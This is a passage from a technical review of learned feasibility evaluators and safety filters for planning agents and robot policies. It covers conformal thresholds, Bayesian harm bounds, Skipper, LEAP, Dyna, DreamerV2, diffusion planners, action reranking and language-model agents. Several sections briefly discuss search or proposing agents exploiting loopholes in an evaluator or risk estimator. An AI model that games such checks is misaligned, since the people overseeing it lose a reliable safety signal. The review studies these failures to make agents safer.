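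The evaluator's mistakes can add to the problem, because Skipper and LEAP use estimated distances both to rule targets out and to compare plans. An estimate that is far too short, like the "wormholes" described earlier, lets an impossible target pass the filter and makes plans that use it look good.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, draws a similar distinction. Good average accuracy can be enough when a score ranks candidates that were produced without access to it, because the errors tend to average out. When a search can exploit the score, the survey requires that the score have no exploitable region, since the search can find one rare mistake and return to it repeatedly. A test on randomly chosen proposals would miss this problem, so it is better to count how often the targets the planner chooses are infeasible.

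### Calibrating the threshold

A score of 0.05 indicates a 5% chance that the agent will reach the proposal only if the evaluator is *calibrated*, meaning that the agent reaches about one in twenty of the proposals with that score. Training does not guarantee that a neural network will be calibrated.

*Conformal prediction* can set a useful threshold even when the scores are badly calibrated. As Wan and colleagues describe it, the method runs a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes, records its errors, and uses a quantile of those errors as the margin for later predictions.

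If an evaluator's designer is willing to wrongly reject 5% of reachable targets, the program could score 99 held-out targets that the agent reached in time, sort the scores, and use the fifth lowest as the threshold. A new reachable target's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold.

The program can limit false acceptances in the same way, using held-out targets known to be infeasible. Suppose the tenth highest score among 99 such targets is 0.42. A threshold of 0.42 accepts about 10% of infeasible targets. If the first calculation gave a threshold of 0.31, no single threshold meets both goals, and the designer has to give up one of them or improve the evaluator.

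Both calculations assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same pool, so their order carries no information. Planning agents violate this assumption in several ways. The agent's policy improves after the calibration, which changes what it can reach. The agent may also face a new task, where the evaluator makes different errors. Finally, the planner selects its targets, so they are not random draws from the pool.

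The selection problem has a fairly simple fix. For each of 99 held-out batches of 20 proposals, the program records the highest score given to an infeasible proposal, then uses the fifth highest of these 99 scores as the threshold. In a new batch, there is a 5% chance that any infeasible proposal scores above the threshold, so the planner can choose freely among the accepted proposals. This threshold is usually stricter, and the 5% figure still holds only if new batches resemble the held-out ones. A variant called robust conformal prediction allows for some difference between the two.

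Getting the labels is harder. On a small grid, a program can calculate which targets are infeasible, but a robot's records show only that it failed to reach a target, which may have been bad luck. The guarantee is also an average over all targets, so the 5% of reachable targets that the agent loses could all lie behind the same narrow gap.

### Bounding the risk when the evaluator is unsure

Another approach accounts for how wrong the evaluator could be, given the evidence so far. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a filter that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm may be too high. The mathematics allows "harm" to be any event that either happens or doesn't, so it would also cover a failure to reach a target.

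Their filter considers many *theories*, each a complete account of how observations arise. It gives each theory a *posterior probability*, which combines how plausible the theory was at the start with how well it predicted the data. For example, four theories might give these risks for one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 2% |
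| C | 0.08 | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 5.4%. A filter with a 10% limit would therefore accept the action, although the risk is 30% if C is true.

Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk among the plausible theories. Their rule takes the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A, B and C but drops D, because D's probability is only 0.02 and the total is 1. The bound is then 30%, and the filter rejects the action. With α = 0.01, the rule also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

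They prove that if

α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the bound, at any step or for any action. The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent can change its behaviour as it learns. The true theory does have to be among those considered, with a starting probability above zero.

They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk predicts a risk at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't specify how much data is enough.

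The team tested these filters on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features add to the reward. If the reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding actions are therefore the most dangerous, so searching for high rewards leads the agent toward dangerous actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

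There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. By the formula, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is small enough to keep even very unlikely theories. In tests of 10,000 episodes per setting, filters with α near 0 rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. So although the guarantee is sound, it was too strict to be useful in this game. With α near 1, the filter rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

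The experiment also shows how small risks add up. One filter used the true probability of an explosion, which a real filter couldn't know, and still allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions at a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep that chance below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per action.

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to practical use. A program would have to estimate the posterior probabilities and search for a cautious theory fast enough for each decision, and a learned approximation of either step could be wrong. They also ask how to stop the agent proposing actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

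### Skipper

Skipper's graph includes the agent's current state and the candidate subgoals. Each link has an estimated reward and discount, and Skipper picks the route with the highest estimated value. Suppose a route through a real state takes eleven steps and a route through a nonexistent state X seems to take six. A discount of 0.9 per step multiplies the final reward by 0.31 on the first route and 0.53 on the second, so Skipper heads for X.

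When the evaluator works, it gives the link from the present state to X a discount of 0. The second route then has a value of 0, so Skipper takes the first. The link from X to the goal may still look short, because the evaluator trains only on transitions that start in real states. That error is harmless as long as the agent has no link into X.

A rejection does Skipper little harm if the graph holds other useful candidates. Zhao and colleagues had it generate twice as many candidates on SwordShieldMonster as on RandDistShift, because SwordShieldMonster has four times as many states. In training, Skipper keeps one graph per episode, so a poor set of candidates stays until the episode ends. In the tests on new tasks, it builds a new graph each time it replans.

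On SwordShieldMonster, Skipper with the evaluator chose far fewer infeasible subgoals of both kinds than the original Skipper and completed more of the unfamiliar tasks. The best training mixture was EPISODE with PERTASK, which suits a grid where temporarily infeasible targets are the main problem. On RandDistShift, which has no such targets, the best mixture was EPISODE with GENERATE. The original Skipper already did well on that grid, so the evaluator could improve its results less.

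### LEAP

LEAP depends more on the evaluator because it commits to one chain of subgoals and has no alternatives ready if a subgoal fails. Its search starts with 512 random chains of up to three subgoals and refines them over ten rounds. At the error rates in the table above, the evaluator could miss about 12 infeasible subgoals in the first 512 chains.

LEAP has no separate rejection step. The evaluator assigns an impossible subgoal a very long distance, so LEAP chooses a shorter chain instead. This works only if the last bin of the histogram counts as a very large number. If it counted as 16 steps, a chain with one impossible link and a three-step link would have a length of 19, and LEAP would choose it over a real route of 23 steps.

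On RandDistShift, LEAP with the evaluator chose far fewer nonexistent subgoals and did better on unfamiliar tasks. The gain was smaller on SwordShieldMonster, though all three mixtures still beat an evaluator trained with EPISODE alone.

The best mixture for LEAP on SwordShieldMonster was EPISODE with GENERATE, although PERTASK is the better source for temporarily infeasible targets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this mixture did best because GENERATE made distance estimates to reachable subgoals more accurate, so some of the improvement in task success may not come from rejecting infeasible targets. How often an agent chooses infeasible targets is a more direct measure of whether rejection works, and it fell in both Skipper and LEAP.

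The default mixture of all three sources was not the best on new tasks in either of Skipper's experiments or for LEAP on SwordShieldMonster. A designer who knows that an environment has no one-way moves can do better by leaving PERTASK out.

### Dyna

For every batch of real transitions, Dyna generates an equally large batch of imagined ones. The program cancels the updates that the evaluator rejects and applies the rest. In the worst case, the evaluator rejects every imagined transition and the agent learns from real experience alone.

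On both grids, the evaluator brought Dyna's value estimates closer to the correct ones and significantly improved its performance. Zhao and colleagues kept Dyna's update rule and removed only the suspect updates, so their results provide the direct evidence that *Hallucinating Value* lacked.

The team tested Dyna on its 50 training tasks, so the results don't show how well the benefit carries over to unfamiliar ones. The evaluator also reduces the number of imagined updates, which might help on its own when the model is poor. A comparison with a version that cancels the same number of updates at random would separate this effect from the benefit of choosing which updates to cancel.

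### DreamerV2

DreamerV2 imagines whole sequences of states, and each state's value depends on those that follow. It combines them in a *λ-return*:

G(sₜ) = r + γ [ (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ G(sₜ₊₁) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, V is the current value estimate, and λ sets how much weight later states get. At the end of the sequence, G equals V.

One impossible state near the end of an imagined sequence can distort the returns of all the states before it. For example, suppose the sequence is s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, with no rewards, λ = 0.9 and γ = 1. The estimated values of s₁ and s₂ are 0.5 and 0.6, but s₃ is impossible and wrongly valued at 5. The return is then 4.56 at s₁ and 4.15 at s₀. If the program rejects s₃ and ends the calculation at s₂, these returns fall to 0.6 and 0.59. The program doesn't update s₂, because the only state after it is the rejected one.

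Zhao and colleagues use three criteria for rejection:

- *Single transitions.* If an imagined state is unlikely to follow from the one before it, the program doesn't use its value. It can still use later states, because a state that is wrong after one transition may be reachable another way.
- *Reachability from the start.* The program checks whether the agent could reach each imagined state from the real state where the sequence began, in any number of steps. This catches errors that build up gradually, when each transition looks plausible but the sequence drifts into an impossible state.
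- *States to update.* If an imagined state is completely unreachable, the program also doesn't update that state's own value.

The first two criteria determine where to cut the returns, and the third determines which states to train with them. A designer can also use the rejection rate at each depth to choose the sequence length. For example, rates of 2% at the fifth imagined step and 30% at the twelfth would be a good reason to shorten the sequences.

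The team tried the method on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 interactions with each video game. In preliminary runs, the evaluator brought negligible gains. Zhao and colleagues think the runs were too short, because DreamerV2's internal representation takes much of the run to stabilize and the evaluator can't learn reliable distances before then. They expect a difference in longer runs, but lacked the computing power to try them.

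The explanation is plausible. The grid experiments lasted 1.5 million interactions, fifteen times as long, and the agents there didn't need a learned test of whether two states match. But other explanations fit the result equally well. DreamerV2 may rarely imagine states that are wrong enough to matter, or the approximate attainment test may be too inaccurate to identify them. Attaching the evaluator to an already trained DreamerV2 agent would help distinguish these explanations, because the agent's representation would no longer change.

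### Computing cost and repeated rejection

Scoring a proposal takes one pass through the evaluator, which needs little compute for a network with three layers. The agent's response to a rejection can need more. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the evaluator accepts 88%, so a planner that replaces every rejected proposal has to generate about 13% more. This adds little time if the generator is fast, but it could delay every decision if the generator is slow.

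Averages can hide states in which the generator proposes almost nothing feasible. If the agent keeps trying in such a state until a proposal passes, it is likely to accept an infeasible one. An evaluator that catches 90% of infeasible proposals has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three, and an 88% chance of passing at least one of twenty. The chance is lower if the generator repeats a rejected proposal, because the evaluator will reject it again. Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces the risk of accepting an infeasible proposal and saves time.

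If the evaluator rejects the agent's last attempt, the agent needs a fallback. Zhao and colleagues suggest random exploration, which is reasonable in a simulation but dangerous around real hazards such as lava. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended when the filter rejected every action.

Some robot planners prepare the fallback in advance. Wan and colleagues describe reachability-based trajectory design, in which every plan ends by braking to a stop. If no new plan passes the check, the robot finishes its last verified plan and stops. This works well when standing still is safe.

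### Falling back on a recovery policy

A robot that has jammed a plug against a socket needs to back away rather than just stop. Like Recovery RL, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) gives the robot a separate recovery policy for such moments. In both, the recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. In *SEVI*, it also takes over when too little evidence supports the prediction.

Their risk critic produces both figures in a single pass. For each state and action, the network returns a risk estimate and three numbers that describe how certain it is. In simplified notation, the uncertainty is

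b / [ v (a − 1) ]

where v is the strength of the evidence, and a and b describe how widely outcomes vary. With a = 3 and b = 1, strong evidence (v = 10) gives an uncertainty of 0.05, and weak evidence (v = 1) gives 0.5. For the plug task, the limit is 0.45, so the weak evidence would trigger a recovery even if the predicted risk were low.

Shithil and Liu chose both limits for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, then kept them fixed. Moving both limits by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task. They give no such figure for unsafe events, which the limits are meant to prevent.

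Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy in advance because a robot that practised recovering would have to explore close to failure. The policy learned from recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures, with 200 recordings for the real robot and 150 for each simulated task. Its reward was higher when the predicted risk was lower.

They tested the system on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block from a stack and placing a nut on a peg, and on a real robot arm that inserts a USB plug. Each cell gives the final success rate and the number of unsafe events during training:

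| Task | No filter | Risk only | Risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stack | 67%; 270 | 77%; 234 | 81%; 154 |
| Nut and peg | 52%; 450 | 63%; 360 | 67%; 310 |
| USB plug (real robot) | 71%; 56 | 66%; 32 | 83%; 15 |

On the real robot, the uncertainty test halved the unsafe events and raised the success rate. Without that test, the new critic made little difference. There were 32 unsafe events with it (the risk-only column) and 35 with a conventional risk critic that used the same recovery policy. The robot results are averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

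The critic still missed many failures. In familiar conditions, it detected 92% of unsafe runs with the block stack, 82% with the plug and 66% with the nut. When Shithil and Liu changed the camera views, the layout or nearby objects, the figures fell to 73%, 57% and 48%. The 90% catch rate in the worked example is therefore optimistic for tasks like these. Shithil and Liu state that the system can't guarantee zero violations.

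Speed was less of a problem on the real robot, which chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds. The critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and a group of five critics, whose disagreement measures the uncertainty, took 8.2, so either would have been fast enough.

Early in training, the robot can switch back and forth between the two policies because the task policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. In the training session that Shithil and Liu plot, interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. SEVI may prolong the switching by recording only the action that the robot carried out. Recovery RL also recorded the rejected proposal so that the task policy could learn what followed from it. SEVI's task policy can't learn directly from its rejected proposals in this way, although the 50 successful demonstrations it starts with may partly make up for that.

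## Evaluators for diffusion planners and robot policies

Testing whether an agent reached its exact target state doesn't work for a robot arm, which almost never returns to the same joint angles. Many robot planners also propose a whole trajectory or a short series of motor commands rather than a target state. Evaluators for these planners therefore need a different training signal. Some compare a proposal with what usually happened in recorded data, and others learn from whether whole tasks succeeded.

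### How a diffusion planner makes a plan

A *diffusion planner* generates a trajectory much as an image generator produces a picture. In Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, a plan is a table in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded trajectories, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a plan, the program starts with a table of pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. A second network can estimate the plan's total reward, and the gradient of that estimate nudges the plan towards higher rewards as the noise is removed.

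Diffuser generates all the steps of a plan together, so it avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one step at a time. But nothing guarantees that each state can follow from the one before, and in mazes Diffuser sometimes plans a path through a wall.

### Corrupting and restoring a plan

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, found a way to detect such plans without labels. They add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The average distance is the *restoration gap*:

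gap(τ) = E[ ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖ ]

Here τ is the plan, ε is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. Restoration tends to leave a plan almost unchanged if it resembles the training data, but it tends to change a path through a wall more, because the training data contain nothing like it. If three restorations of an ordinary path are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 away from it, the gap is the average distance, 0.5. If the distances for a path through a wall are 2, 2.5 and 3, the gap is 2.5, and a threshold of 1 separates the two.

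Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold can keep both false acceptances and false rejections rare. The proof assumes that the network's corrections are small for every feasible plan and larger by a set margin for every infeasible one, which comes close to assuming that the method works. The diffusion model also checks its own output, so if it has learned a false rule about the maze, it may accurately restore a plan that follows that rule.

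In their main experiments, the team used the gap to repair plans instead of rejecting them. They trained another network to predict the gap and used its gradient to reduce each plan's predicted gap during generation. This can lead to plans whose gap the network predicts wrongly, so they added a safeguard that discourages the predicted gap from depending too heavily on isolated parts of the plan.

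Most of the tests used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data on which a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. In the largest maze, Diffuser's score rose from 123.5 to 135.4 with the guidance, and to 143.9 when the safeguard was added. In the smallest maze, where infeasible plans are rarer, it rose only from 108.6 to 109.5. The average over nine simulated walking and running tasks rose from 75.3 to 81.6. On a separate test in which a simulated arm stacks blocks and 100 means success, the score rose from 48.8 to 61.0. When the planner had a larger budget in the largest maze, performance without the safeguard fell, as one would expect if a longer search finds more of the predictor's mistakes.

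### Checking the first steps

Several newer diffusion planners generate many plans without guidance and use a critic to choose among them. The critic then has to find rewarding plans and also reject infeasible ones. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* that these jobs conflict when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because looking for high value encourages the critic to extrapolate beyond the data, while judging feasibility requires it to stay close to the data. Their method, SAGE, uses a separate evaluator to judge feasibility.

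SAGE learns only from recorded trajectories, without rewards or new interaction. It first trains an encoder to turn states into lists of numbers from which a network can predict the encodings of later states. It then freezes the encoder and trains a predictor f to estimate the next encoding from the current encoding and the action. During this stage, it also shuffles the actions between examples and penalises f if its predictions remain accurate. This discourages f from ignoring the action, one of the failures that Hansen and Wang found in their world model.

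The evaluator's score, called the *energy*, is the average prediction error over the first K steps of a plan:

E(τ) = (1/K) Σ ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖, summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

where zₖ is the encoding of the plan's state at step k and aₖ is its action. If the action wouldn't lead to the next state in the plan, the energy should be high. The program discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest J − λE, where J is the critic's value and λ is 0.1. For example, a plan with a value of 1.00 and an energy of 0.8 gets 0.92. It beats a plan with a value of 1.05 and an energy of 1.6, which gets 0.89.

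SAGE's energy differs from feasibility as Zhao and colleagues define it. Their evaluator estimates whether the agent's policy would reach a target. A diffusion plan already contains the actions to take, so SAGE only has to check whether those actions would have the planned results. The plan starts from the agent's present state, so if every step is sound, the plan can't lead to a temporarily infeasible state. SAGE checks only the first ten steps, but the agent makes a new plan after each action. Longer checks did worse, because at 20 steps or more the predictor's errors build up and averaging can hide a brief impossible stretch.

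To test the energy, Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions in short stretches of recorded trajectories and measured how well it could be used to detect those stretches. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAGE scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the four groups of tasks and averaged 0.98, compared with 0.88 for two simpler predictors. The test favours SAGE somewhat, because its training also used shuffled actions.

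The effect on task performance is smaller. Lu and colleagues compared SAGE with DV, a strong planner that generates many plans and ranks them by value, using the same generator and critic in both:

| D4RL tasks | DV | With SAGE | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Kitchen manipulation (2) | 81.8 | 85.6 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 81.6 | 84.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |
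| Point in a maze (3) | 161.6 | 163.1 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

The intervals reflect variation between test episodes, so variation between training runs could add to the uncertainty. Most of the kitchen gain comes from one of its two tasks, where the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6. SAGE made planning 6.8% slower.

SAGE may help more when the planner considers more plans. With 500 candidates in a maze, DV sometimes chose paths through walls or outside the maze, while SAGE suppressed these failures. Discarding too many plans or giving the energy too much weight hurt performance, because the planner preferred plans that were easy to carry out over plans that earned more reward.

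### Checking an imagined scene

Some robot planners generate only actions and use a world model to predict the resulting states, which then need checking. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluator for a frozen world model. The world model divides each image into 196 patches and predicts a list of numbers for each patch.

MEND trains on real transitions. The program adds noise to the real next state, and a network that also sees the present state learns which way to move the noisy state to make it valid again. Given a prediction from the world model, the network produces a correction s, and the evaluator's score is its squared size:

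D = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²

where z is the present state and ẑ the predicted next one. A large correction suggests that ẑ can't follow from z. Unlike an evaluator trained with GENERATE, this network never sees the world model's predictions during training. It therefore doesn't have to be retrained for each new version of the model, but it has to extrapolate from random noise to the model's real errors.

In two simple navigation environments, MEND detected wrong predictions with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. A much simpler method, which fits a single bell curve to valid states, scored 0.65 and 0.63. Alrasheed and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median, so half the predictions counted as wrong. The scores therefore measure how well MEND detects larger errors, and predictions with larger errors may not always show impossible scenes.

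The correction has a separate part for each patch, so it also shows where the error is. MEND scored 0.71 at locating errors in the first environment and 0.87 in the second, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Errors become more concentrated as the model predicts further ahead. In long sequences, the fifth of the patches that MEND ranked as most suspect contained more than 80% of the total error.

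The correction reduced the error of single predictions by only 6.4% and 3.0%, and Alrasheed and colleagues haven't tested whether this improves a planner's decisions. Part of the error moves the prediction to a different but valid state, where nothing looks wrong. MEND also ignores the action, so it will accept a state that the agent could have reached by doing something else. Checking predictions against the action didn't help (AUROC 0.49), because even the wrong predictions were usually consistent with the action.

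An imagined scene can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for a driving simulator, along with a *probe*, a small network that predicts from the model's internal state whether there is an obstacle ahead. The probe had an AUROC of 0.85 when the model had just received a camera image. On imagined states, the AUROC fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after fifteen.

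The planner chose its actions from those imagined states. On one test route, it avoided all nine obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates and the team switched on several related driving aids, but it avoided none without any of this help.

The world model had five prediction heads, and disagreement between them is a common warning sign that a prediction is unreliable. Here it failed to detect the loss of the obstacles. Its AUC for telling scenes with obstacles from scenes without them was 0.52, barely above chance, because the heads lost the obstacles in the same way and continued to agree.

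The study used only one trained model. It also trained the probe on observed states, so part of the probe's decline may come from unfamiliar inputs. A fixed difference between observed and imagined states would explain a single drop at the first step, but not the further decline afterwards. Training a probe on imagined states would show whether the information is gone. If it is, no evaluator that reads only the imagined state can use the obstacle to reject a plan. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reading the latest camera image and the proposed action.

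### Reranking a robot's actions

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) presents V-GPS, a method that improved generalist robot policies without changing them. These policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. One of them often gripped objects badly, dropped them too early or held them too long. Generalist policies can produce different actions for the same scene, so V-GPS samples several and uses a learned value function to choose among them.

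The team trained the value function on about 175,000 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot. The recordings had no rewards, so the team gave the last three steps of each episode a reward of 0 and every earlier step −1. The end of a successful demonstration thus replaces the attainment test. With a discount of 0.9, an action five steps from completion is worth about −4.1, one ten steps away −6.5, and one that never leads to completion −10. The value function therefore resembles the grid evaluator's distance estimate, with task completion as its only target.

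The value function is a form of pessimistic critic, except that its training doesn't push an action's value below that of a reference policy. When the robot acts, V-GPS chooses action aᵢ with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, aᵢ) / β)

where Q is the value and β controls how strictly V-GPS follows it. With β = 1, an action worth −4.1 would beat one worth −6.5 about 92% of the time. A smaller β makes the choice stricter.

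On six tasks with a real robot arm, V-GPS raised the average success rate from 24% to 44%. Success at putting a mushroom on a cloth rose from 35% to 70%, mainly because V-GPS kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. In simulation, the same value function improved the average results of five policies by 1 to 16 percentage points. Success fell on some individual tasks, such as placing a spoon on a towel, where one policy dropped from 52% to 46%.

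V-GPS can only choose from the actions that the policy offers, so it can't help if they are all bad. Nakamoto and colleagues also expect it to have trouble with entirely new objects and instructions, because its value function was trained on data from only two kinds of robot. The value function learned roughly how well the best behaviour in the recordings would do, so it may give a high score to a grip from which a skilled operator would finish easily but the robot's own policy would fail.

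### Learning from the robot's own runs

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained their evaluator, HDH, on the policy's own behaviour. They ran a frozen policy 100 times on each task and recorded whether each run succeeded. HDH then learned to estimate

Q(x, U) = P(success | x, U, and the frozen policy acts afterwards)

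where x is the current scene and recent history, and U is a series of eight motor commands. This is the feasibility of finishing the task under the agent's own policy, with the end of the run as the time limit.

HDH labels every series of actions in a successful run a success and every series in a failed run a failure. It doesn't use bootstrapping, so errors don't pass from one estimate to another, but the labels are noisy. If the robot grips a bowl well and then drops it, the good grip also counts as a failure. Averaging out this noise takes many runs, and a policy that usually succeeds provides few failures. HDH does avoid two problems of the grid evaluator. The policy is frozen, so feasibility doesn't change while HDH learns, and the training runs had no filter that could hide false rejections.

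In use, the policy proposes two action sequences and the robot executes the higher-scoring one. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing between the two at random gave 77.5%, so having a second proposal didn't help without the evaluator's scores. Each figure comes from 600 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 3.5-point gain would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On three tasks with a real robot, the gain was larger, from 44.7% to 67.3%.

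HDH increased the time for each decision by 5.4%, to about 0.72 seconds. Hsieh and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, to choose between the proposals. GPT-5 took about 28 seconds and GPT-6 Astra about 7, and neither did better than HDH, although GPT-5 was tested on only 60 episodes. Unlike the general-purpose models, HDH needs a separate evaluator and new training runs for every task.

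Other successors change what the evaluator reads or how the robot uses its score:

- *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) uses a video model to predict how the scene will look after each proposed series of actions, and a critic compares the predicted images. Its choices depend on the video model, so an object that fades from the video could mislead the critic.
- *VeriSpace* (2026) trains its evaluator to judge small geometric differences between actions as well as progress towards the goal.
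- *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tests whether a small probe on a frozen policy can pick the better proposals. Over three tasks, success was 42.4% with the probe, 36.9% with a random choice and 31.1% with the policy's own default choice. About half the gain over the default therefore came from sampling alone. One of the tasks showed no clear gain, and episodes took more than twenty times as long as with the default choice.
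- *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses a critic to steer the policy's actions while the policy generates them, so it isn't limited to a few finished proposals. Success rose by 25 percentage points over three tasks. Steering in random directions lowered it by 13, which shows that the critic's direction matters.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) treats updating the policy and reranking as independent ways to improve a robot, and freezes the policy to measure the critic's contribution separately.

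The evaluators also differ in where their training data come from:

| Evaluator | What it scores | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap (Lee and colleagues) | a whole plan | plans generated by the diffusion model |
| SAGE (Lu and colleagues) | the first ten steps of a plan | a fixed set of recorded trajectories |
| MEND (Alrasheed and colleagues) | an imagined next state | recorded real transitions |
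| V-GPS (Nakamoto and colleagues) | a motor action | demonstrations on two kinds of robot |
| HDH (Hsieh and colleagues) | a series of eight actions | the frozen policy's own runs |

The critics in *VaLoP* (2026) also learn from a frozen policy's own runs, but they use bootstrapping. Ten networks score each series of actions, and the final score is their average minus half the standard deviation, which penalises actions the networks disagree about.

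SAGE and MEND, like Dyna's evaluator, judge single transitions, where only the environment matters, so data from other agents are less of a problem for them. Whether an action leads to a finished task also depends on what the robot does next, which in principle gives evaluators such as HDH an advantage over V-GPS. But the HDH and V-GPS experiments used different policies and tasks, so their success rates don't show which source of data works better.

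### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Wan and colleagues compare the evaluators in their survey by *availability* and *credibility*. Availability is higher when a verdict takes few resources to produce, arrives early and can be requested often. Credibility is how well a high score predicts success at the task. They find that credibility tends to fall as availability rises.

Human judges come closest to assessing what the task is meant to achieve, but their time is expensive. Written rules take little computation to apply and can give strong guarantees if they describe the task correctly and the program has the location of every object. Learned evaluators can score every step of a run, but they may fail on situations unlike their training data. Signals that a policy or world model already computes require almost no extra computation, but they describe the model directly and the task only indirectly.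 One such signal, the disagreement between prediction heads in the driving study, missed the obstacles entirely.

The trade-off generally holds, but there are exceptions. HDH was about ten times faster than GPT-6 Astra and at least as successful, although it first needed 100 runs of each task. Early verdicts are harder to trust because HDH has to predict the result before the robot moves, whereas the result is known at the end of a run.

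Wan and colleagues describe three ways to validate an evaluator. The most common is to compare its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of runs. They recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the number of runs, how often two human judges agree and how well calibrated the evaluator's scores are. In one study they discuss, an evaluator's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and videos from a world model, so an evaluator meant for imagined plans needs to be tested on them.

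Another way to assess an evaluator is to measure how well a policy trained on its verdicts performs. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it requires a full training run. For an add-on evaluator with a frozen policy, the equivalent test compares task success with and without the evaluator, as the V-GPS and HDH experiments did.

The most demanding test of an evaluator is to search for behaviour that gets a high score but fails the task. Wan and colleagues suggest a related test for a policy trained against an evaluator, which is to also score it with a panel of evaluators it never trained against. If the original evaluator's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, only a quarter of the improvement shows up in the panel's scores. Wan and colleagues found no shared robotics benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit a learned evaluator, and all the agreement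 rates and performance gains they collected came from tests that did not search for high-scoring failures.

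## Evaluators for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a program gives a large language model a task, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command and appends the result, and the model writes the next command. The agent therefore makes its proposals in text, as commands and written plans.

Take a coding agent that has to fix a bug in a copy of some software. Its infeasible proposals take three main forms:

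- It calls a tool that doesn't exist. No amount of extra work will make the call succeed, so this corresponds to a permanently infeasible target.
- It proposes a step whose precondition fails, such as running a program before installing a library the program needs. The agent can often fix this with a few more steps. If it has deleted the only copy of a file, though, a plan to edit that file is temporarily infeasible in the strict sense.
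- It bases a plan on a false claim about the present state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an agent that issues a command to open a door, writes that the door is now open, and plans to walk through it while the door is still shut.

In the grid tasks, the program supplied the current state, so only the target could be wrong. A language-model agent keeps its own written account of the current state, and false claims in that account are a new kind of error. If a plan is feasible from the state described in the account but not from the real one, an evaluator that reads only the account will accept it. The evaluator therefore also needs the raw output of the tools.

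Some of an evaluator's checks don't need to be learned. For example, a few lines of code can look up a tool's name in the list of available tools. Learning matters more for preconditions that nobody has written down and for predicting whether a plan will work.

### What replaces the attainment test

On a grid, the function h checks whether the agent has reached its target. For language-model agents, several other checks can take the place of h, and they differ in how soon they produce a result and how informative that result is.

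Tool errors appear immediately and take no extra work to collect. But an error doesn't always indicate a bad step. For example, a coding agent may run a failing test on purpose to reproduce a bug. A command can also succeed and do the wrong thing. Software tests are closer to the goal because they check how the finished code behaves, but they usually evaluate only the end of a run. Many everyday tasks have no tests, so the only signal is whether the user is satisfied.

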